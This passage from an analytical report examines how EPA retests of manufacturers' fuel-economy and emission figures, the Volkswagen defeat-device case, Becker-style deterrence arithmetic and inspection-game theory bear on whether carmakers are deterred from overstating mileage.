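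The parallel rule for emission tests is stricter. If EPA determines that the two sets of equipment or procedures do not correlate, it accepts none of the manufacturer's data for certification until the company resolves the problem. Without accepted data, the company cannot certify its new models. *A Historical Review of the U.S. Vehicle Emission Compliance Program* (He and Jin, 2017) describes withholding the certificate as a powerful tool for negotiating with manufacturers.

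The correlation power makes even a modest number of retests more informative, because each retest gives evidence about both one car and the laboratory that produced all the company's figures. The power is less useful against a company that overstates the fuel economy of a few selected models and reports the rest accurately.

### Pass and failure counts

EPA has published counts of confirmatory tests that vehicles passed and failed. A pass means the car met an emission standard, not that its mpg figure matched the manufacturer's. The 2007 counts come from EPA's *2007 Progress Report* (2008), and the others come from EPA's report for the following model year.

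| Test | Failures, model year 2007 | Failures, model year 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| City cycle | 53 (18%) | 41 (14%) |
| Highway cycle | 2 (1%) | 0 |
| High-speed cycle | 14 (11%) | 6 (5%) |
| Evaporating fuel | 2 (7%) | 3 (8%) |
| All tests | 71 of 718 (10%) | 50 of 724 (7%) |

The text of the 2007 report gives 26 failed tests rather than 71. The 26 may be the number of vehicles and the 71 the number of individual runs, since EPA later explained that its failure counts include repeats of the same test.

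A manufacturer whose car fails an emission test can request another run, and the result of that run is the official one. Often the car passes. Other cars fail because of a fault that the production cars won't have, and the manufacturer repairs the fault and tests again. The remaining failures come from real engineering problems, and the manufacturer usually has to change the engine calibration of every car in the group. That happened eight times in model year 2007, including with the Hyundai Sonata and the Range Rover, and three times in 2008.

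Those recalibrations are good evidence that retests find real errors. Manufacturers had already tested these cars and reported that they met the standards, and without the retests they would have sold cars with emissions above the limit. The counts are much weaker evidence about fuel economy errors, because EPA did not publish how often its mpg results disagreed with the manufacturers'.

### What a retest takes as given

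The calculation above assumes that the overstatement arises in the manufacturer's laboratory, for example from a badly calibrated instrument or a favourable run. EPA repeats the measurement with different equipment and staff, so it can expose such errors. But it uses the manufacturer's road-load figures, car and software, so an error in any of these affects both laboratories' results equally.

**Road load.** The rollers resist the car's wheels with the force that the manufacturer has declared. If that force is too low, the engine does too little work and burns too little fuel. Suppose a car would get 40 mpg with the correct road load and gets 44 with the declared one. The manufacturer and EPA both set their rollers to the declared force, so both measure about 44. The mileage is overstated by 10 percent, but the chance of a flag is 2 percent, the same as for an accurate figure.

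EPA can find this error only by measuring the road load itself. After new regulations in 2012, it began auditing road loads to check manufacturers' compliance. The audits uncovered violations that led to a $100 million civil penalty, according to the Inspector General.

EPA retests a pre-production car that the manufacturer provides. If the company built it with more care than it will give the cars it sells, both laboratories will measure a car that no customer can buy. The emission rules offer some protection by requiring the car's settings to be within production tolerances. Settings outside those tolerances must be corrected before the test, and the manufacturer must explain the correction in an engineering report. EPA can then decide not to use the car.

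The better check is to test cars that customers already own. According to EPA's *Private Vehicle Testing*, the agency tests about 150 of these a year. It finds owners in southeast Michigan through state registration records and pays those who volunteer. The programme mainly checks pollution controls, but EPA also lists tests of used cars among its ways of checking window stickers. Because the cars are a few years old, the manufacturer may have sold most of the affected vehicles by the time EPA finds a problem.

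**Software.** A standard test cycle follows the same published speed schedule every time, so a modern car's computer can easily recognise it. A manufacturer can program the computer to control the engine, gearbox and exhaust treatment differently when it detects that schedule. EPA's retest follows the same schedule, so the car behaves in Ann Arbor as it did in the manufacturer's laboratory.

### Volkswagen and the special tests that followed

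Volkswagen exploited this last weakness with its diesel cars. US rules allow a device that changes how the emission controls work in response to temperature, speed or similar conditions only if the manufacturer discloses it and it fits one of four exceptions, such as protecting the engine from damage. An illegal device of this kind is called a defeat device. Volkswagen did not disclose its software, which recognised the test and switched off important parts of the emission controls in normal driving.

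EPA learned of Volkswagen's high diesel emissions from an outside study, in which West Virginia University tested in-use diesel cars in 2014 for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. California's air regulator then ran its own tests. In September 2015 EPA alleged that Volkswagen's 2.0-litre diesels emitted up to 40 times more pollution than the standards allowed, and in November it alleged that the 3.0-litre diesels emitted nine times the limit.

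EPA gave its Inspector General three reasons for missing the fraud: few diesels were on the market, Volkswagen had hidden the software, and EPA's confirmatory tests used only the standard cycles. Even a retest rate of 100 percent would not have exposed a device that worked only during those cycles.

Experts outside EPA told the Inspector General that there had been no clear warning sign, and that people had assumed US penalties and damage to a company's reputation would deter fraud. But there had been general warnings. EPA had brought several earlier cases over defeat devices, including one against Volkswagen in 1974 for failing to disclose two of them on about 25,000 cars. Analysts who later re-examined Colorado's remote sensing data also found anomalies in Volkswagen's emissions from before the West Virginia study.

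EPA changed its methods within days of announcing the allegations. In September 2015, it told manufacturers that it might test any vehicle using driving cycles and conditions that could reasonably be expected in normal use, in addition to the standard cycles. This "special testing," as the agency calls it, includes altered versions of the standard cycles, new cycles, and drives on roads with portable instruments that measure the exhaust.

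An altered cycle can expose software that looks for the standard schedule, because the software may not recognise a changed one. Without such software, a car's emissions should change in proportion to the change in the cycle. If a small alteration makes emissions jump, the car was probably programmed to treat the standard cycle as a special case. The manufacturer also can't program the car for a test whose details it doesn't know, which is why the Inspector General recommended that EPA explain special testing to manufacturers in general terms without revealing its methods.

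Special testing soon led EPA to accuse Fiat Chrysler, in January 2017, of using an illegal defeat device in 2014 to 2016 diesel versions of the Jeep Grand Cherokee and Dodge Ram 1500. The Inspector General concluded that special testing was effective, but found that EPA had no written procedures for when to use it and might drop it when money was short. The number of compliance staff had stayed flat since 2012 while certificate applications increased, and special tests added to the work.

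Special testing is harder to use for fuel economy. EPA can compare emissions in a road test with a legal limit, but a car has no single correct mpg on an unfamiliar cycle. EPA would have to show that the car used more fuel than the change in driving could explain. Software can inflate mpg, however. During the diesel investigation, EPA and California's regulator discovered that some of the company's gasoline cars changed gear differently during the test, which sometimes saved fuel there but not on the road.

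### How the sticker corrections came to light

That discovery led to one of the corrections on the list that EPA keeps of window stickers with inflated mpg values. In August 2024 the list covered the following cases:

- **Volkswagen group** (some Audi, Bentley, Porsche and Volkswagen gasoline cars, model years 2013 to 2017): regulators found the gear-change software while they were investigating the company's diesels.
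- **BMW** (four versions of the 2014 Mini Cooper): EPA measured the road load of production cars and found that it was higher than BMW had reported.
- **Mercedes-Benz** (two versions of the C300 4-matic, 2013 and 2014): an EPA audit, of a type that the list does not specify, found results that differed from those the company had submitted.
- **Ford** (six models, five of them hybrids, 2013 and 2014): Ford told EPA that it had underestimated factors such as air drag and tyre friction.
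- **Hyundai and Kia** (most of their 2012 and 2013 models): EPA investigated the companies' test data, for reasons that the list does not state. The companies had understated their cars' road load, and they paid the $100 million civil penalty that followed EPA's road-load audits.

None of these corrections is listed as the result of a routine confirmatory test, although such a test may have played a part in the Mercedes-Benz case or the Hyundai and Kia case. Three of the five involved road load, which a standard retest does not check, and one involved software that responded to the test.

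Some of the errors were much larger than the tolerance. The combined figure for Ford's Lincoln MKZ Hybrid fell from 45 to 38 mpg, and the highway figure for one version of the Kia Soul fell from 35 to 29 mpg. The Volkswagen group's corrections were no more than 1 mpg combined for any car. If Ford's error had arisen in its laboratory, one retest in Ann Arbor would almost certainly have exposed it. But the error was in the road load, so EPA could have retested the car every year and confirmed the wrong figure each time.

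The pattern in emission enforcement is similar. He and Jin highlight six cases from 1978 to 2015 and trace only one, a 2003 settlement with Toyota, to certification tests. That case also depended on tests of cars in use. The other five came from state vehicle inspections, EPA research, an EPA investigation and, for Volkswagen, independent road tests. He and Jin chose the six cases for the lessons they offer, so the cases are not a representative sample.

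Both lists probably understate what confirmatory tests achieve. When EPA catches an inflated figure before a car goes on sale, its own result becomes official, so there is no public correction to list. The lists mostly contain inflated figures that a retest missed or that EPA never retested.

Even so, the cases suggest that q depends at least as much on the source of an overstatement as on its size. Suppose half of all 4 percent overstatements come from the laboratory and half from an understated road load. With a standard deviation of 1.5 percent, a retest would catch about 75 percent of the first group and 2 percent of the second, or just under 40 percent overall. The average is probably lower for deliberate overstatement, because a manufacturer that knows how the retest works can choose a method the retest won't expose.

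## Whether a 15 percent retest rate can deter overstatement

EPA retests a minority of vehicles, and a retest misses many overstatements. If the sampling rate p is 15 percent and the detection probability q is just under 40 percent, EPA has about a 6 percent chance of catching a carmaker that inflates one figure. Whether that deters the company depends on how much it would lose if caught and how much it would gain if not.

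### The deterrence condition

The standard way to weigh the two comes from the economist Gary Becker, whose *Crime and Punishment* (1974, a reprint of his 1968 article) treats an offence as an ordinary economic choice. A person commits it if its expected utility (the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) is higher than that of the best alternative.

For a carmaker, let g be the gain from an overstated figure. If EPA exposes the overstatement, the company loses g and also pays a penalty S. Assume that the company is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average result and not about how widely the results vary. The probability of exposure is p × q, or pq, so the average result of overstating is

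(1 − pq) × g − pq × S

Overstating stops paying when this is zero or less, which happens when

S / g ≥ (1 − pq) / pq

The right-hand side is the odds that a company overstates without being caught. The table gives the penalty needed to deter overstatement at p = 0.15. The examples use the 1.5 percent standard deviation between laboratories assumed in the previous section.

| q | Example | Chance of exposure (pq) | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
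|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A retest that never misses | 15% | 5.7 |
| 0.75 | A 4 percent overstatement that arises in the laboratory | 11% | 7.9 |
| 0.5 | The same, at 3 percent | 7.5% | 12.3 |
| 0.25 | The same, at 2 percent | 3.8% | 25.7 |
| 0.1 | The same, at about 1 percent | 1.5% | 65.7 |
| 0.02 | An understated road load, which a retest flags only by chance | 0.3% | 332 |

Small overstatements are the hardest to deter, even though they earn less. Suppose the gain is proportional to the size of the overstatement, so that 1 percent is worth $1 million and 4 percent $4 million. Based on the table, the penalty needed to deter the overstatement would then be about $32 million for 4 percent and about $66 million for 1 percent. Regulators are unlikely to fine a company twice as much for the smaller overstatement, particularly when the discrepancy is well within the tolerance.

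The formula slightly exaggerates the penalty needed when the error arises in the manufacturer's laboratory. EPA's result replaces the company's even if nobody notices anything wrong, so the company loses its gain whenever EPA retests the car. The condition becomes S / g ≥ (1 − p) / pq, which lowers the 65.7 to 56.7 and leaves the 5.7 unchanged. This adjustment does not apply to an understated road load, because EPA's rollers reproduce the understatement.

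Legal writers often start from a similar rule. *Deterrence and Damages* describes a "multiplier principle", which sets the ideal penalty at the harm divided by the probability of punishment, so an offence with a 25 percent chance of punishment calls for a penalty of four times the harm. In the carmaker's case, the total loss on exposure, g + S, has to be at least g/(pq), which is also four times the gain when pq is 25 percent. That total includes the lost gain itself, so S must be at least three times the gain. The legal rule uses the victim's harm and the deterrence condition uses the offender's gain, but for an inflated mpg figure the two are probably close, since much of what the company gains is money that buyers overpay.

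### Why tax evasion raises the same problem

Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied Becker's approach to income tax in 1972. A taxpayer can declare some income and pay tax at rate t, or hide it and pay a higher rate θ if the tax authority finds it. Sandmo, in *An Evasive Topic*, a later review, gives the condition for hiding at least some income as

t > pθ

In the terms used above, the gain on each hidden dollar is t and the penalty S is θ − t. The taxpayer therefore faces the same condition as the carmaker if every audit finds the hidden income. If θ is twice t, the penalty equals the gain, and evasion pays unless the probability of detection is at least one half.

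The condition does not depend on risk aversion. A cautious taxpayer hides less than a bold one, but still hides something if the odds are favourable, because the risk on the first few dollars is so small. A cautious carmaker would likewise be drawn to a small overstatement, which is the kind a retest is least likely to catch.

Critics of the model have pointed out that it seems to predict far too much evasion. Realistic audit rates are well below 10 percent, so almost everyone should cheat. Sandmo offers several explanations of why they don't:

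- People may believe that the probability of detection is much higher than it is.
- Employers report wages to the tax authority, so an employee who hides them is almost certain to be found out.
- Exposure brings social stigma.
- Cheating can trouble a person's conscience, which acts like an extra tax on evasion.

The first two are weaker for carmakers. A large manufacturer can estimate the retest rate from its yearly dealings with EPA's laboratory. And EPA receives no independent report of a new car's fuel economy, whereas a tax authority receives reports of wages from employers. Stigma may well be stronger, because a carmaker has a brand to protect and a court case or a sticker correction makes the news. Engineers also have consciences, and many companies would presumably report honestly at any retest rate. The deterrence condition concerns only companies that would cheat if it were profitable.

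### When the only consequence is a corrected number

If S is zero, a company that overstates gains (1 − pq) × g on average, which is positive whenever the chance of detection is below 100 percent. At a 15 percent chance of detection, the company keeps 85 percent of the gain on average, and at 50 percent it keeps half. Retesting more vehicles lowers the average profit from overstating but never makes honesty more profitable.

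The fuel economy rule is close to this case. Section 600.008 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which governs retests, lets EPA replace the manufacturer's result, reject the test vehicle, or recalculate the fleet average if the company's data turn out to be unrepresentative. It does not prescribe a fine. A company that has to accept the true figure is no worse off than if it had reported it in the first place.

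The only severe measure in the section is EPA's power to reject all of a manufacturer's fuel economy data. This could delay the launch of several new models, so S is not strictly zero, but a company that overstated the fuel economy of one or two models would probably not trigger a rejection.

Sometimes the company keeps some or all of the gain. Corrected stickers apply only to cars that have not yet been sold, and the correction can come after the last one is sold. EPA expected corrected values for the Volkswagen group's gasoline cars, some from model year 2013, to appear on the government's fuel economy website by September 2019. Unless it had to compensate buyers, the company kept whatever it had earned from the higher figures. When a company keeps all of its gain, the required penalty is 1 / pq times the gain, which raises each multiple in the table by one.

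### One discovery that exposes a whole range

So far this section has treated each vehicle as a separate gamble, but when EPA finds one false figure, it can check the company's other figures. The corrections by Ford, Hyundai and Kia each covered several models.

Suppose a company overstates 20 vehicles, EPA selects each independently with a 15 percent probability, and exposing one leads EPA to all the others. The chance that EPA retests none of them is 0.85 to the 20th power, or about 4 percent, so the chance that it retests at least one is about 96 percent. If every retest exposes the overstatement, the penalty needed to deter the company is only 4 percent of its total gain on the 20 vehicles, compared with 5.7 times the gain when a retest exposes only the vehicle tested.

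The advantage shrinks as q falls. At q = 0.5, the chance that at least one retest exposes the company falls to 79 percent, and the penalty must be 0.27 times the total gain. At q = 0.1, the chance falls to 26 percent and the penalty must be 2.8 times the total gain, still far below the 65.7 for an isolated vehicle.

Linked detection still fails to deter overstatement if there is no penalty. A company that can lose only its gains will limit how many figures it inflates, because each extra one puts the others at risk. With p = 0.15, q = 1 and S = 0, it does best by overstating fuel economy for about six vehicles, and on average it keeps a little over twice the gain from overstating one. At q = 0.1 the best number is about 66, so a company with 20 vehicles would overstate all of them.

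Selecting vehicles in groups can also weaken the result. EPA's 2007 test counts suggest that it retested several vehicles in many of the test groups it picked. If the 20 vehicles belong to five test groups and EPA retests either all or none of each group, the chance of retesting at least one vehicle falls from 96 percent to 56 percent.

### Flaws that every retest misses

The 26 percent figure is calculated as if each retest had an independent 10 percent chance of exposing the company. That would be reasonable if the overstatements arose separately, for instance from lucky runs on different days, but it is wrong if all 20 figures come from the same faulty procedure.

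Suppose the company uses one method to measure road load, and it understates the road load of every car. Every retest would miss that error, so the second and third would add no information to the first.

One could model the shared flaw as visible either to every retest or to none. An average q of 0.1 then means a 10 percent chance that the flaw is visible. EPA exposes the company only if the flaw is visible and EPA retests at least one of the vehicles, so the chance of exposure is 10 percent times 96 percent, or 9.6 percent.

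| Average q | Chance of exposure if retests are independent | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the total gain | Chance of exposure if all 20 share one flaw | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 0.04 | 96% | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 79% | 0.27 | 48% | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 26% | 2.8 | 9.6% | 9.4 |

More retests would help if each retest detects or misses overstatement independently, but hardly at all if they all succeed or fail together. With 100 overstated vehicles and a 10 percent chance that a retest detects the overstatement (q = 0.1), the chance of at least one detection rises to 78 percent in the independent case but is at most 10 percent in the shared case.

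Even these figures overstate how well retests catch deliberate cheating, because the company knows whether a retest can detect its flaw. If it has chosen a flaw that retests can't detect, its chance of exposure is near zero, whatever the average across all companies. Only a different check would catch it, such as EPA's own measurement of road load or a test on an unfamiliar driving cycle. Three of the five sticker corrections on EPA's list involved road load, so this is a common way for the calculation to go wrong.

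### The case for few retests and large penalties

Becker's model can also be used to argue that 15 percent is more than enough. A risk-neutral offender responds only to the probability of punishment multiplied by its size, so halving the probability and doubling the punishment leaves the number of offences unchanged. Catching offenders uses up police time or, in EPA's case, places at the laboratory. A fine only moves money from the offender to the government, so it costs society almost nothing beyond the expense of collecting it. The cheapest policy is therefore a very low probability of punishment with a very high fine.

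If an industry tested 1,000 vehicles a year, EPA could cut its retests from 150 to 10 and still deter overstatement with a large enough penalty. If every retest of an overstated vehicle exposed the overstatement, a penalty of 99 times the gain would keep a risk-neutral company honest, and a smaller one would work for a risk-averse company. The penalty could be much lower if catching one overstatement led EPA to the company's others. At a 5 percent retest rate, EPA would have a 64 percent chance of picking at least one of 20 overstated vehicles, and a penalty of about 0.6 times the total gain would be enough.

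Becker did not think this described real offenders. He cited studies of seven serious crimes in the United States in which the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect than the severity of punishment. In his model, this means the offenders like risk, so pushing the probability towards zero is no longer best. But studies of crimes like burglary and car theft are weak evidence about how a carmaker's engineering department responds to the risk of being caught.

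A more practical difficulty is that the law may cap the fine, or regulators may hesitate to impose it, and the retest rate must then rise to compensate. With a penalty of twice the gain, EPA would have to retest a third of all vehicles if retests always caught overstatement, and two thirds if they caught it half the time. With a penalty equal to the gain and retests that caught overstatement half the time, it would have to retest every vehicle.

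In the basic theory, the best fine equals everything the offender owns. Polinsky and Shavell (1991) showed in *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* that when some people are richer than others, the best fine is generally below the wealth of the richest and may be below that of most people. A carmaker could usually pay the multiples in the first table for a single model, so its wealth seldom limits the fine. More often the limit is the statute or the government's reluctance to ruin a large employer. Adam Smith raised a similar objection to heavy tax penalties in 1776, as Sandmo recalls, because they could bankrupt the evader and deprive the community of his capital.

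A penalty that the government seldom imposes deters less than its size suggests. EPA's list of five corrections mentions a legal settlement only for Hyundai and Kia, though the list is not a record of penalties, so other companies may have paid something. If only one in five exposed overstatements led to a penalty, the 5.7 in the first table would become 28.

Polinsky and Shavell similarly argued in *Punitive Damages* (1998) that, for deterrence in private lawsuits, courts should ordinarily award damages beyond the harm only if the offender had a significant chance of escaping liability. An automaker that inflates a fuel economy figure has such a chance. If courts only repay buyers' losses in the few cases that come to light, overstating remains profitable on average.

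### Honest mistakes and short careers

The condition assumes that somebody at the company decides to overstate, but a carmaker can also get a figure wrong by accident. The prospect of a fine cannot deter a mistake directly, although it gives the company a reason to check its work. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998), a survey of the field, treats mistakes, the relations between a company and its employees, self-reporting and misjudged probabilities as separate extensions of the basic theory, and all four bear on fuel economy.

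Ford found its own error and told EPA. If the penalty for a concealed overstatement were exactly large enough to deter, hiding such an error would cost a company g on average. Reporting it would cost g for certain, because the company would have to correct the figure, plus any penalty for the reported mistake. So a company has no financial reason to report an error unless the penalty for reporting is about zero or the penalty for hiding is well above the deterrence level. A large automatic fine for every wrong figure, including self-reported ones, would discourage companies from reporting road-load errors like Ford's, which an ordinary retest cannot find.

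When overstatement is deliberate, the person who decides on it may not bear the penalty. A manager who needs a good figure to launch a car on time benefits within months, while the Volkswagen group's corrections for model year 2013 reached the public about six years later. If each year of delay makes a loss count 10 percent less to the manager, who also has an even chance of having left the company after six years, the penalty counts for about 27 percent of its face value. If the company also keeps its gain in the meantime, the total loss it must face for the penalty to deter overstatement rises from 6.7 times the gain to about 25 times, even when every retest exposes the overstatement.

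Companies can shorten this delay themselves, for example by recovering bonuses or having a separate department check the figures. A larger penalty on the company gives it more reason to do this, so S still matters, though less directly than in the formula.

### Detection by outsiders

The chance of exposure does not depend on EPA's retests alone. Owners notice their fuel bills, consumer groups run their own tests, and employees can talk. If outsiders have a probability o of exposing an overstatement, independently of EPA, the total chance of exposure is

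1 − (1 − pq) × (1 − o)

If a retest has a 10 percent chance of catching an overstatement (q = 0.1), the penalty must be 65.7 times the gain for EPA's retests alone to deter it. Adding a 10 percent chance of exposure by outsiders raises the total chance of detection from 1.5 to about 11 percent and lowers the required penalty to 7.8 times the gain. Outsiders contribute most where retests are weakest, because someone driving a car on a real road is not using the manufacturer's road-load figure.

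Outsiders are much better at finding large errors than small ones. Many owners could notice the 7 mpg gap on the Lincoln MKZ Hybrid, but hardly anyone would notice the Volkswagen group's errors of 1 mpg or less. Outsiders also can't test a car until it is on the road, so they usually find the problem after the company has made much of its gain from the overstatement.

### How the 2025 and 2026 changes affected the stakes

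Two recent changes in US law have altered g and S. Section 40006 of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which became law on 4 July 2025, cut the maximum civil penalty for missing the fleet-average standards to $0, according to the law firm Sidley's *Congress Eliminates Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Penalties*. The rest of the fuel economy statute and its regulations stayed in force. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker* gives the same date and section.

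The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which runs the fleet-average programme, then told carmakers by letter that it would charge no fines for any model year back to 2022, according to The Detroit News' *Trump regulators to zero out fuel economy fines dating to 2022* (2025). It had not yet assessed the fines for those years. Companies that fell short in 2022 therefore escaped a penalty that was in the statute when they built the cars, which may make them take other penalties less seriously too.

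The other change is that EPA repealed all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, including those for model years already built. *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), the final rule, was published on 18 February 2026 and took effect on 20 April. EPA concluded that the Clean Air Act gave it no authority to set the standards. The rule kept the testing and reporting requirements behind the fleet averages and window stickers, so carmakers still have to measure fuel economy and EPA can still retest their cars. Opponents had until 20 April to ask a federal appeals court to review the repeal, and a court could in principle restore the standards.

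| Change | Effect on the gain from overstating | Effect on the loss if EPA finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet-average fines cut to zero, July 2025 | A higher average no longer saves a fine | A lower recalculated average no longer leads to a fine |
| Greenhouse gas standards repealed, effective April 2026 | A low CO2 figure no longer helps to meet a standard or earns credits | The company has no credits to forfeit and no greenhouse gas standard to breach |

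Manufacturers earned the credits by beating the greenhouse gas standard and could save or sell them. The repeal ended both practices, according to *EPA Rescinds 2009 Endangerment Finding, Eliminates Federal Vehicle Greenhouse Gas Standards* (2026) by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The credit provisions for the fleet-average programme remain. A manufacturer that expects a later Congress to bring back the fines may still want a high average on record.

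The loss of the greenhouse gas standards probably weakens S more than the loss of the fines does. A fine on a recalculated fleet average mostly took back the company's gain, which the deterrence condition already counts as lost. The $100 million that Hyundai and Kia paid was an additional penalty, and EPA's list describes the case as a Clean Air Act settlement. An inflated mpg figure implies an understated CO2 figure, because the laboratory calculates fuel use from the carbon in the exhaust. Before 2026, the same false figure could put a company in breach of a CO2 standard under that Act, but it no longer can.

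EPA can still act under the Clean Air Act if a false road load also hides a breach of the remaining standards, such as those for nitrogen oxides, but often there is no such breach. When EPA and BMW retested the 2014 Mini Cooper with the correct road load, the cars met the emission standards and only the fuel economy figures had to change.

The fuel economy statute may also provide a penalty. The U.S. Code's *Civil penalties* provision sets a general penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation of section 32911(a), and each day a violation continues counts as a new one. The provision alone does not settle whether a false window sticker violates that section.

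### Rough values for the gain and the penalty

The assumed car from the beginning has a true sticker value of 30 mpg combined, which a 5 percent overstatement raises to 31. If a buyer drives 15,000 miles a year and fuel costs $3 a gallon, the extra mile per gallon appears to save about $240 over five years. If the company sells 50,000 cars and buyers pay the full $240 more for each, it gains about $12 million. If they pay half of that, it gains about $6 million.

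The other gains were once larger. The overstatement adds 2 mpg to this car's contribution to the fleet average. At an assumed fine of $15 per car for each tenth of a mile per gallon below the standard, that would have saved a company that was missing the standard roughly $300 per car sold. The $300 is an upper limit, because the company may have had a cheaper way to deal with the shortfall than paying the fine. According to the Harvard tracker, some carmakers chose to pay the fines instead of building more efficient vehicles. The overstatement also lowers the car's reported CO2 by about 10 grams per mile, or 2 tonnes over an assumed 200,000 miles, which is worth $80 in credits at an assumed price of $40 a tonne. The total gain could have been about $620 per car before July 2025, but was down to about $240 by October 2026.

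The gain from overstating fuel economy can still be much larger for a car near a gas guzzler tax threshold, because the tax applies to every car sold.

If overstating one model's fuel economy gains the manufacturer $12 million and p = 0.15, the first table implies that deterrence requires a penalty of $68 million if every retest exposes the overstatement, $148 million if half do and about $790 million if one in ten does. Hyundai and Kia paid $100 million for most of the cars they sold in two model years. Assuming a round one million cars, the penalty was $100 per car. The correction to the automatic Hyundai Elantra's rating, from 29 mpg city and 40 highway to 28 and 38, amounts to about $290 in fuel over five years on the same assumptions. The penalty was smaller than the gain on that car if buyers paid even half of that $290 extra for it.

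If the general penalty of $10,000 a day applied to false stickers, the maximum would depend heavily on how the law counts violations. If a year of false stickers on one model counted as a single continuing violation, the maximum would be $3.65 million, about 0.3 times the gain. If each of the 50,000 cars counted as a violation, the maximum for one day would be $500 million, about 42 times the gain.

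Without such a fine, the main part of S is damage to the company's reputation. If a carmaker loses 10,000 sales after exposure, at a profit of $2,000 each, S is $20 million, or 1.7 times the gain on a single model. Deterring overstatement at the 15 percent rate would take 5.7 times the gain, even with perfect retests.

The result changes for 20 such models with linked detection and a total gain of $240 million. The $20 million is then 0.08 times the gain, twice the 0.04 needed for deterrence if every retest exposes the overstatement. So bad publicity alone could stop a company from inflating its whole range by a method that retests can detect. The company would still profit, on average, from inflating only four or five models. And if the 20 models shared a flaw with only a 10 percent chance of showing up in a retest, deterrence would require a penalty of about $2.3 billion.

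## Why audit theory mixes random and targeted selection

EPA randomly selects some vehicles to retest and targets others. Tax offices, arms inspectors and ticket inspectors face the same choice between random and targeted checks, and economists and game theorists have worked out the effects of each.

### Why an inspector should be hard to predict

An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector who cannot check everything and another party who may gain by breaking a rule. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys its uses, which include arms control, auditing and environmental surveillance. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes it from quality control, where faults happen by chance rather than through an adversary's strategy.

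If EPA retested every seventh vehicle that a manufacturer submitted, the company could count its submissions and overstate the fuel economy of the other six. If EPA always retested the best-selling engine instead, the company would overstate the rest. Any fixed plan has this weakness, because the company cheats where EPA doesn't look, and EPA then wants to look there. This cycle ends only when EPA chooses partly at random.

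Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, works out the right amount of chance for ticket checks on public transport in Munich. A passenger either pays the fare f or travels free and risks a fine b. The two cost the same on average when the probability of a check is

p = f / b

With an assumed fare of €3 and a fine of €60, the inspectors need to check 5 percent of passengers. This is the deterrence condition from the previous section, with the fare as the gain and the fine as the total loss on exposure.

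Some passengers still dodge the fare in this model. If everybody paid, checks would bring in no fines, so the transport authority would cut them and dodging would pay again. The share of dodgers settles at the cost of a check divided by the fine, which is 2.5 percent if a check costs €1.50. At that point the fines just cover the cost of the checks.

A bigger fine reduces dodging here only because the authority keeps the money. If the inspector instead earns a fixed reward for each offender caught, raising the penalty leads the inspector to check less and leaves the offence rate unchanged. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) describes this result as a paradox that undermines the case for deterrence.

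The paradox depends on an inspector who cuts back when there is little to find. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who commits in advance to the same random schedule. The other party then obeys the rule for as long as inspections remain. EPA is more like this inspector than like the Munich authority, since it sets its target number of retests in advance. The commitment works only if the other party knows about it and believes it, so EPA can disclose the odds of a retest as long as it hides which vehicle comes next.

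Random selection also has to keep companies from knowing when no inspections are left. In von Stengel's model the other party sees each inspection and can count how many remain. With one inspection over four quarters and a penalty equal to the gain from one successful violation, his formula gives a 20 percent chance of an inspection in the first quarter. If the inspection is still unused, the chance rises to 25 percent in the second quarter, 33 percent in the third and 100 percent in the fourth. Once it has happened, the company can cheat safely until the year ends. EPA would create this problem if it gave each manufacturer a fixed quota of, say, four retests a year, because a company retested four times by spring would know that it was safe. A random draw with no upper limit per company avoids this.

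In 1997 Munich's city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost of the ticket inspectors. Avenhaus suggests that the checks were not truly random, because regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could start work. He also notes that the inspectors took too little account of differences in how often and when passengers travel. In studies of arms control, he and others found that inspectors should put more effort into the categories where violators gain most, and that violations concentrate there as well, so checking everyone with equal probability is not the best plan.

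### Cut-off rules and what they leave alone

Targeted selection uses information that an equal lottery does not use. In *Income Tax Compliance in a Principal-Agent Framework*, Reinganum and Wilde (1985) compared random audits of income tax returns with a cut-off rule, under which the tax office audits everybody who reports less than a set income and nobody who reports more. They found that random audits are "weakly dominated", which means that the cut-off rule never does worse and sometimes does better.

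Caltech's *The Tax Compliance*, a 1986 magazine article about this research, explains that people with incomes below the cut-off report them truthfully because an audit is certain. People with higher incomes understate them, but only down to the cut-off, where they are safe from audit. The tax office therefore audits only people who have no reason to lie, and it finds nothing. It must still do these audits because they stop high earners from reporting even less.

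In fuel economy, high results are the suspicious ones. Suppose EPA retested every car whose result was more than 3 percent above what it expected, and no others. If it expected 35 mpg from a certain kind of car, any result up to 36.05 mpg would avoid a retest.

| True figure (mpg) | Most profitable report | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 36.5 | 36.5, because EPA will retest it | None |
| 35 | 36.0 | 2.9% |
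| 33 | 36.0 | 9.1% |

The rule limits overstatement on an average car, but a manufacturer can overstate most on the car that falls furthest below EPA's expectation, because the inflated figure still looks normal.

Italy's tax agency gave small firms software that calculated their presumed revenue, and exempted those that declared at least that much from one type of audit. Di Gregorio, Paradisi and Sartori (2024), in *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance*, examined more than 26 million of the software's files from 2007 to 2016. Declared revenues clustered just above that cut-off, more so where other signs of evasion were stronger.

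From 2011 an Italian reform widened the difference in audit risk between firms above and below a published cut-off, one group of sectors at a time. Firms above the cut-off became less honest relative to others, and firms below it became more honest. On balance, reported gross profits in the affected sectors rose by 16.2 percent over six years. Di Gregorio and colleagues conclude that the published cut-off worked better than a secret rule would have, but they base this comparison on a model, because Italy did not run a secret rule alongside it. The cut-off also differed by firm, so it depended on how well the agency could predict what each firm should earn.

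### Random selection among the suspicious

Reinganum and Wilde compared the cut-off only with a lottery that gives everybody the same odds, so their result does not rule out other kinds of random audit. An inspector can use a lottery with higher odds for suspicious reports. This often takes fewer audits than a strict cut-off, because deterrence does not require auditing every suspicious report. If the penalty is four times the gain, a 20 percent chance of exposure is enough, so an inspector who checks every suspicious report does five times the necessary work.

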